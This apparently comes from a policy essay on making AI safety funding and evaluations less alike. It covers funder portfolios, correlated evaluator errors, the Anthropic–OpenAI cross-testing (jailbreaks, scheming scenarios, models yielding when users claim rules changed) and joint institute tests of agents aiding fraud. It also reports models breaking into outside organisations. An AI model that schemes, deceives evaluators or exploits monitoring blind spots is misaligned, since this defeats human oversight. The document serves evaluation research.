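The table leaves out the labs, none of which seems to publish a budget for safety research. As a very rough guess, a lab with 5,000 employees, 3% of whom work on safety at a cost of $1 million each, would spend $150 million a year before paying for computing power. Three such labs would together spend more than any philanthropy except Coefficient.

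Government grants are also missing, and the known ones are fairly small. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes grants of up to £200,000 each to 20 projects, at most £4 million in total, to protect infrastructure and other systems that use AI. In the United States, two federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, jointly offer universities about $1.5 million per project for a year of work on topics such as interpretability and control.

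### What the money buys

No current survey seems to break down the whole field's funding by research agenda. The closest figure covers one funder in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a database that uses an AI model to check its entries, reports that 68% of Coefficient's recorded technical safety grants went to evaluations and benchmarks. The recorded grants came to only $28 million, a sixth of what Coefficient says it committed that year to technical safety, security and training together, so this is weak evidence about the rest. Longterm Wiki also reports that Coefficient offered about $40 million in 2025 for proposals in 21 research areas, but the number of areas doesn't show how evenly the money was spread.

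A few very large grants now matter more than an open call of that size. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, known for work on controlling AI systems even if they try to subvert their safeguards. Another $68 million over three years goes to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These organisations do quite different things, but the grant to Resolution is about 17 times the combined value of all 1,276 grants that BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made by November. Spending is therefore much less varied than a count of projects would suggest.

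The other funders have different interests, according to Manifund. Macroscopic supports work on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original funder, favors ways to restrict AI, such as speed limits and off-switches. Projects on such different topics can still share an assumption.

The best evidence that a second funder helps comes from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it admits that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more worthwhile, while the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting such research. Coefficient also claims that it can usually point outside donors to grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as its main backer's marginal grants, partly because that backer turns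 down some good opportunities. This is an appeal for money, and its clearest example is conservative policy groups, not unusual technical research, but the admission carries some weight because few funders publicise their own blind spots.

### Programmes that looked for new approaches

The Alignment Project is the largest recent attempt to bring other disciplines into alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also get computing power and advice from the institute's researchers.

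The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could restrain AI systems, and physicists at Stanford who want to make the outcome of training easier to predict. Another grant goes to LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI. Dung and Mai had suggested this kind of public support for it.

So the programme did reach beyond the usual methods. But none of its shortlisting criteria (relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability) measures how a proposal differs from the others. The timetable in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* also allowed only one week between the deadline and the first decisions. With hundreds of applications and so little time, reviewers would probably find it easier to recognise a good version of a familiar idea than to judge whether an unfamiliar one made sense.

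The first grants date from February 2026, so it is too early to judge the research. That month the UK AI Security Institute promised another round in the summer, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although other academic grants should follow. A physicist or economist who has just entered the field may need several years of support, which a single grant doesn't provide.

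ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, funded a narrower approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, aimed to use advanced AI in safety-critical settings with mathematical assurance that it would behave safely. One part was to build the mathematical tools, and another was to build specialised AI systems that could use them. In June 2025, DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) listed an £18 million competition for a single team to lead the machine-learning work.

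Five months later ARIA changed course because general AI systems had improved faster than it expected. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that broadening the tools would now achieve more than paying for specialised AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the second part as cancelled. According to ARIA, the programme is now applying its tools to cybersecurity under a new director, Nora Ammann.

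This was a reasonable response to new evidence, and it saved ARIA from spending £18 million on a plan whose premise had weakened. It also made the programme less distinctive, because ARIA kept the mathematical tools but will presumably rely more on the general-purpose models that everyone else uses. When mainstream technology improves quickly, an unusual agenda can drift towards it without anyone deciding that diversity was a mistake.

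An earlier fellowship, Refine, was set up to help people develop new alignment agendas, and another, PIBBSS, to bring in researchers who study intelligent behavior in biological and social systems. Refine's organisers reported that both had partly failed to find people with a wide enough range of backgrounds, although they had explicitly looked for them. A biologist or lawyer who sees only openings for machine-learning engineers may never think of applying.

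Funders with much more money describe a similar shortage. The post *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support, so Coefficient is now searching directly for people to start organisations. This takes far more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* mentions that Coefficient had to close an open call to make the change. Headhunting can fill gaps that staff have noticed, but an open call can also bring in ideas they would not have thought to look for.

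### Do funding calls discourage some methods?

Researchers may also drop an unusual method before they apply for funding. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about studies with human participants, such as interviews and experiments on how people use AI. Researchers in every discipline wanted to do more of this work. They rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4), followed by lack of funding (2.3).

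Bo and colleagues recommend that funders allow for the higher cost of studying people working with AI. One interviewee had to abandon such a study because it would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. At those prices, a funder who counted papers per dollar would choose 300 computational papers over the one human study, even if only the human study could answer the question.

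They also argue that calls written around technical topics put other researchers off, and they cite the Alignment Project as an example. The survey did not test their inference, and there is some evidence against it. The programme funded economists and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists, and one interviewee who reviews grants had seen funders become more open to research on AI's social effects. But nobody knows who read the call and decided not to apply.

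The technical researchers rated human studies lower, relative to other methods, than social researchers did, but they were less hostile to them than this debate might suggest. The study's estimates imply that they still considered human studies more useful than other methods for serious existing risks. For serious future risks, they rated the two about equally. The sample probably leaned towards people who like such research, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge.

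Supervisors can have the same effect as funders. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions they cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A funder who judged the thesis by its title would miss how it differed from that research.

### Choosing by assumption

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, proposed sorting research by its assumptions. Some groups assume that future AI will work much like today's, so they experiment on current systems. Others don't assume this and rely more on theory. Researchers also differ on whether to define safe behavior explicitly or have a system learn it from data, and on whether a safe AI should be one system or many separate parts that check each other. Krakovna considers an agenda worth funding if it helps cover the reasonable assumptions, even when most researchers doubt it.

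The gaps Krakovna listed, such as safety work on less popular learning algorithms, predate large language models, but a funder could use the same method today. It would first write down what has to be true for each grant to succeed. Suppose a funder wants at least one method that can catch a model deceiving its developers, and already supports four agendas.

| Agenda | Experts can recognise a deceptive answer | The model acts the same in tests as in use | Internal activity reveals deception |
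|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review of answers from real use | needs this | | |
| Debate between two models before an expert | needs this | | |
| Staged tests that experts score | needs this | needs this | |
| Probes of internal activity | | | needs this |
| Agendas left if the assumption is false | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Three of the four agendas fail if experts can't recognise a deceptive answer, so the list is less varied than it looks. The next grant should go to work that doesn't depend on expert judgement, such as building software that automatically checks a model's records for forbidden actions.

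To estimate how much worse that agenda could be and still deserve the money, suppose the funder thinks the assumptions in the table have independent chances of 70%, 60% and 50% of being true, in that order. Suppose also that each agenda has a 40% chance of producing a working method if everything it needs is true. The four agendas then have a 61% chance of producing at least one such method. In about three-fifths of the cases where they all fail, experts don't help because they can't recognise the deception at all.

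A fifth agenda that relied on experts would have a 28% chance of working (0.7 × 0.4) and would raise the total to 67%. An agenda independent of all three assumptions would do as much good with a chance of only 16%. If the funder were 95% sure of the experts, though, the independent agenda would need a chance of 34%, compared with 38% for the one that relied on them. Difference is worth paying for only to the extent that the funder doubts what the existing grants share. (Whether to split a fixed budget at all is a separate question, since here the fifth grant takes nothing from the other four.)

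These probabilities are invented, and a real funder's would not be much better. But the count in the bottom row doesn't depend on them, and it already shows where to look. Filling in the table is harder. Dung and Mai's table of alignment techniques contradicts their own text in places, so a funder should have several people, including critics of each agenda, fill in its table independently.

A table also can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed. Krakovna mentions a simple remedy, which is to remove the poor proposals and then choose among the rest by lottery. If 10 of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted proposals had used unusual methods, a lottery for 60 grants would have funded about six of them on average, while a panel that ranked them last would have funded none. The lottery works even if nobody can explain what makes the ten unusual, but it can't fund proposals that reviewers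 have already removed.

The funder also needs to decide in advance when to end a grant. It's better to base that decision on a test of the assumption the agenda depends on than on whether the agenda lags behind the leading one, since a neglected agenda nearly always will. For the record-checking software, researchers could train several models to secretly deceive their users and count how many the software catches. Suppose a workable agenda would pass this test 80% of the time and an unworkable one 20% of the time. An agenda with a 20% chance of working before the test has a 50% chance after passing and about a 6% chance after failing. In the example above, 6% is well below the 16% that justified the grant, so after a failure the funder should stop and try something else.

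The popular agendas need the same kind of test. If experts were bad at spotting the planted deception, the funder would have reason to doubt three grants at once.

### Fake differences and like-minded panels

Once funders reward dissimilar agendas, applicants will learn to make their work look dissimilar. A team can describe ordinary work in the vocabulary of another discipline, or change a detail that doesn't matter. Differences can also be superficial by accident, as when the coding agents wrote in different programming languages but still failed on the same inputs. To test for this, funders can ask applicants what discovery would ruin their agenda but leave the leading ones intact. Someone who can't name one is probably relying on the same assumptions as everyone else. The answer may still be wrong or dishonest, so where planted flaws are available, funders should also compare which ones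 each method misses.

The way reviewers' votes are combined also affects how many unusual proposals get funded. Suppose each reviewer likes 70% of familiar proposals and 30% of unusual ones, and they judge independently. If two reviewers must agree, 49% of the familiar proposals and 9% of the unusual ones get through. If any one of three reviewers can approve a grant alone, 97% and 66% get through. But if the three have identical tastes, only 30% of the unusual proposals get through, because the second and third reviewers like only what the first already liked.

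Some funders already let one or two people approve a grant. SFF lets about 40 people each approve quick grants from an individual budget of roughly $400,000–500,000. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. That makes it easier for one enthusiast to back an odd idea, although the grantmaker and the approver work for the same organisation.

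SFF also tried dividing its evaluators into three tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. It expected the Freedom track to recommend $2–4 million, but that track recommended $31 million, more than twice as much as the Main track. Splitting up the evaluators can evidently change where the money goes, but nobody has yet shown that the resulting projects depend on different assumptions. The head of the organisation that runs the round also wrote that its process had led to confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

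A more drastic solution is to have more large funders. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that people correct each other's mistakes better in separate organisations than in one office. He describes strategy meetings at which grantees asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. If grantees drop ideas before Coefficient has seen them, its staff can't correct for this by being more open-minded. Lewars runs an advisory firm for donors and a fund of his own, a conflict of interest he discloses.

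He also gives the main objections. New foundations may hire from the same small pool of people and so bring no new opinions. Having more funders who can act alone also makes it more likely that one will back something harmful. In the example above, a harmful project that each reviewer likes 10% of the time gets through 1% of the time if two must agree, but 27% of the time if any one of three can approve it. Lewars thinks a handful of funders who share their opinions with each other would avoid most of this danger. SFF has tried something similar by asking nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30–35 disputed grants, without letting them veto any.

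Many unusual ideas are unpopular because they are bad, so a funder should find out why people rejected an agenda before treating it as neglected. If several competent teams tried it and it failed for reasons that still apply, its chance of working may be far below the 16% in the example, and its novelty is irrelevant. If reviewers merely found it unfamiliar, or nobody has built the tools it needs, the rejection is much weaker evidence against it. A funder can then learn more from a small grant to test the central assumption than from another round of reviews.

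## How could institutes make their evaluations less alike?

A safety institute that already has one good evaluation of an AI model can pay for a second one much like it, or for a cruder one that works differently. Suppose each evaluation estimates how often the model misbehaves, and the first estimate has an error variance of 1. If a second estimate is equally accurate but its errors correlate with the first's at 0.8, the best combined estimate has an error variance of (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9.

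A fully independent evaluator with variance v lowers the combined variance to v / (v + 1), because the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. That is also 0.9 when v is 9. The independent evaluator can therefore have nine times the variance, or typical errors three times as large, and still be as useful as the near-copy. For any correlation ρ, the break-even variance is

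v = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between AI judges from different companies. At that correlation, an independent second evaluator is more useful than a correlated one only if its variance is less than about 2.3 times as large. A much weaker independent evaluator is worth hiring only if the alternative is very similar to the evaluator the institute already has.

The calculation assumes that both estimates are unbiased and that the institute knows their variances and correlation. If the institute wrongly assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent, adding the second evaluator can make its estimate worse. Suppose it gives the weaker evaluator a weight of one tenth, which would be right if the errors were independent, but they correlate at 0.5. The combined variance is then 1.17, compared with 1 for the first evaluator alone. With those weights, any correlation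 above about 0.19 makes the combined estimate worse than the first evaluator's.

When a single warning is enough to delay a model's release, independent tests also delay more safe models than tests that make the same errors. The table assumes two tests that each wrongly flag 5% of safe models and miss 10% of dangerous ones.

| | Errors correlate at 0.8 | Errors independent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that at least one test flags | 5.95% | 9.75% |
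| Dangerous models that both tests miss | 8.2% | 1% |

Most institutes would probably accept the extra false alarms to catch the additional dangerous models. If they acted only when both independent tests gave a warning, they would avoid nearly all false alarms but let 19% of dangerous models through. A better rule is to have one warning trigger a closer examination instead of an automatic delay, although those examinations cost money.

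### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the tests could run. They published their results on the same day in August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, in which a Claude model played the user in long simulated conversations with four OpenAI models and two Claude models. Claude also generated the simulated settings and scored the transcripts. OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models for resistance to jailbreaks, obedience to conflicting instructions, invented facts and scheming, and compared them with its own models.

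In a joint exercise, Anthropic and OpenAI both found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse than OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Anthropic used simulated users who asked for harmful help, and OpenAI used a library of jailbreaks. Their agreement is better evidence than two runs of the same test would have been.

The exercise also exposed faults in the tests. OpenAI's automatic grader often misclassified refusals when a model redirected the user instead of bluntly declining. These errors occurred with every model, but more often with Claude. After reading the transcripts, OpenAI's staff concluded that grader errors caused most of the apparent gap in jailbreak resistance between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI would have seen fewer of these errors if it had tested only its own models.

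Anthropic had a similar problem. It ran the OpenAI models in text-only software that it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues attribute the mistakes almost entirely to the unfamiliar setup. They don't think it changed their results on misuse, but it made the more complex tests of deception harder to interpret.

Results sometimes differed even between one company's own tests. Anthropic's main auditing agent worked through 250 prepared prompts in long conversations, and o3 did as well as or better than the Claude models on most measures. A second agent chose its own approaches and mostly used short exchanges, and o3 showed no advantage in its tests. The agents ran on different Claude models, and different Claude models scored their results, so their search methods may explain only part of the difference.

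OpenAI's tests give a clearer reason to vary the search. In one, a model acting as a mathematics tutor had to avoid giving away answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 both did well, but Sonnet tended to give in when users claimed the rules had changed, while o3 tended to give in when they appealed to authority or a good cause. A test with only one of these attacks would have ranked the two models wrongly.

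The two companies' evaluations still shared some blind spots in this exercise. Both companies relied heavily on AI graders, and each tested the other's models through a public interface. Anthropic had to leave out tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. OpenAI had developed almost all of its 13 scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, so it may have missed situations in which only Claude would scheme.

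OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and wanted more standard software for future rounds. Anthropic, however, thought such close coordination took too much work to become a large part of its testing, and considered publishing tests more scalable. Publishing takes less work, but if every lab adopts the same published tests, their evaluations will become more alike.

### What the institutes' joint tests found

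Government institutes have cooperated more closely. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). In an earlier exercise, the network examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

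*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a third exercise, on AI agents, in which all the members except the United States took part. The exercise aimed more to improve shared methods than to rank models. The first half tested whether two agents would help with fraud or leak private information. Each agent received 156 tasks in nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests on one software platform, and human annotators and two AI judges marked the results.

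Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. The annotators recognised this as malicious, but both judges classified it as harmless, so adding the second judge didn't help in that case.

The human verdicts were also an imperfect standard. Annotators disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Each institute also marked the languages its own staff knew. If an agent did worse in one language, the shared protocol could not fully separate the effects of the agent's behavior, the quality of the translation and the strictness of the annotators.

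Local expertise helped with interpretation. Canada's institute noticed that agents often completed only part of a harmful task in Farsi but finished the same task in English. This was because the agents were worse at using the translated tools, not because they were more careful in Farsi. The Canadian team therefore expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improve.

In the second half of the exercise, the UK, Australian and EU bodies ran two open models on two shared sets of hacking tasks, then changed settings such as the prompt and the available tools. The choice of task set had a large effect on how often the models succeeded, but the changes in settings had no significant effect. Institutes that vary their prompts but share a task set may therefore gain little independence, although the exercise covered only two models and a few variations.

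The shared tasks also contained errors. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another, the agents needed to download a file their machines could not reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. On one of the two task sets, a keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's, though the problems may not have caused all of those failures. Institutes that used these tasks without checking them would all tend to underestimate what the models can do, and their agreement would seem to confirm the result.

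Seah and colleagues found these faults because people read the transcripts. Comparing the institutes' scores would not have revealed them. The report by Seah and colleagues also has an inconsistency that a second reader might have caught. The detailed results show that one model did worse as its outputs became more random, but the recommendations name the other model.

### Do the new assessors use different methods?

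After their models broke into outside organisations in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company. METR therefore works inside both labs. This makes the labs easier to compare, but a mistake in METR's approach could affect both assessments.

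OpenAI's four assessors do different things. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

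These assignments use many methods, but they mostly divide the work instead of repeating it. If Apollo misses a model's attempt at sabotage, METR might catch it, because its alignment assessment probably overlaps with Apollo's. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests and Goodfire has a different task, so neither is likely to provide a full second check.

The assessors may also depend on the same incomplete evidence. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If OpenAI leaves something important out of the material it provides, all four could miss it, even if they analyse the rest in different ways.

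OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Evaluators would have even less evidence if staff were afraid to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the three violated its policies on sensitive information.

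Even limited access lets assessors see things that ordinary outside tests miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Five organisations that test only the final version will all miss a problem that appears only during training or internal use. Having one of them test earlier could make their results more independent than adding a sixth to test the final version.

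The existing commitments don't require this kind of difference. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and the passage CNBC quotes is a request for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A lab could meet that request by hiring one firm to rerun the lab's own tests.

Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks, with some exceptions. But the code doesn't call for the outsiders to use a different method from the company's.

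Most of the public debate is about financial independence. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators went further in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the assessment.

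These rules make an evaluator less likely to soften its verdict to please a client, but they do much less to prevent honest mistakes. An auditor with no financial ties to a lab will still share the lab's errors if it uses the same questions, AI judge and test environment. Institutes could ask each assessor to list what it shares with the lab and with other assessors. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, and it could include such a list in that explanation.

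### Five ways to make evaluations differ

Institutes can vary the questions, the judge, the test environment or the evaluator, or have two evaluators answer the same question separately.

| Option | Shared error it could expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test sets | Faulty questions, or answers that leaked into training data | Results are harder to compare |
| Different kinds of judges | Mistakes common to AI judges | Human review takes a lot of time |
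| Independently built environments | Software faults, or a setup that favors one lab's models | Engineering, and another environment to secure |
| Rotating evaluators | A long-serving evaluator's blind spots | Lost experience and a less consistent record |
| Blind duplicate evaluation | Anything that only one evaluator notices | Nearly twice the work |

**Separate test sets** would have limited the damage from the misnamed file. But if two institutes each used 156 tasks of their own and agents passed about half of them, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 11 percentage points between the institutes' pass rates, so they could not tell whether a 10-point gap reflected a real difference. Sharing perhaps a fifth of the tasks would help, because the institutes could compare results on those directly and keep the rest different.

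**Using different judges** is cheapest when an institute adds another company's model, but Kohli's panel suggests that this brings little independence. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends combining AI judges with human review and rule-based checks, though it says more diverse systems may be less consistent or efficient. A rule-based check could, for example, search an agent's records for a payment to a forbidden account. The check would miss anything its author had not foreseen, but an AI judge's misreading of the request would not affect it.

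Human review is more flexible and much slower. In the network's exercise, the two agents produced 2,808 transcripts across nine languages. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 470 hours to read them all. Reading a random tenth would take about 47 hours and would be enough to estimate how often the AI judges differed from people, to within about five percentage points.

**Independently built environments** need more engineering. Labs might want several suppliers, since one company's faulty environments affected four labs in the Irregular case, but each additional environment is another that someone could leave open by mistake. Running a sample of tasks in a second existing setup would take less work. For example, when Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it could have run some of the tests in software that OpenAI had built for those models.

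**Rotating evaluators** limits how long a blind spot lasts. If one evaluator always misses a certain danger and another would catch it, alternating between them exposes the danger one release late instead of never. Each model still gets only one check, though, so rotation protects poorly against a danger that could cause a catastrophe the first time it appears. New evaluators also need time to learn how a lab works, which is a serious drawback when a visit lasts only six weeks. If the old and new evaluators assess one model together during the handover, the institute can see how much of any change in results comes from the change of evaluator.

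In **blind duplicate evaluation**, two teams examine the same model for the same kind of problem and record their findings before seeing each other's. It costs the most, but it can give a rough estimate of how many problems both teams missed, even without an answer key. Suppose the first team finds 20 problems and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the problems the first team found. If it also found half of all problems, the total is about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five remain undiscovered.

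Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some of them, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. The method requires the two catches to be independent. If both teams tend to notice the same easy problems, their lists overlap more and the estimate of what remains is too low. The five in the example would then be closer to a minimum than a best guess.

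Neither of the joint exercises worked this way. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly ran different tests and exchanged results before publication. In the network's exercise, the institutes did use a small form of blinding. They kept the AI judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet so that the verdicts would not influence the human annotators, a precaution they had learned from an earlier round.

### What should stay the same?

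The network is also developing common standards. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), announces its first guidance document for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, bring out a model's full abilities, score its answers and keep records. AISI expects agreement on these points to make evaluations easier to compare.

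This is a strong argument, because two institutes can learn little from a disagreement if they don't know whether it comes from the model or from their settings. For example, one institute might stop an agent after 100,000 tokens and another after a million. In the network's exercise, one model had solved more than half the tasks in the easier set by 125,000 tokens, and both models had stopped benefiting much from extra tokens before they reached a million. An institute with a very low limit would therefore have found the models less capable.

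Common standards reduce diversity less when they cover how institutes report and secure their tests than when they prescribe the tests. Two institutes can both publish their token limits, sample sizes and results for each task while using different tasks and judges. The results for each task are especially useful because they let others measure how much two evaluators' errors overlap on tasks they share. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons, to prevent misuse and to keep it out of training data.

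Institutes could also agree on which claims they are trying to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Two teams could test the same claim with different methods, say by staging situations that could elicit misbehavior and by studying the model's internal activity. If their conclusions differed, it would at least be clear that they disagreed about the same claim. But a developer might leave out the claim that most needs testing, so outside evaluators should be able to add their own.

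No institute has the resources to duplicate every test. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which results would change the next decision, and to start with light tests that show whether a closer look is worthwhile. By that standard, a blind second evaluation makes sense when a lab is about to release a model based on one favorable result, but much less sense when the first evaluation has already given the lab a good reason to wait.
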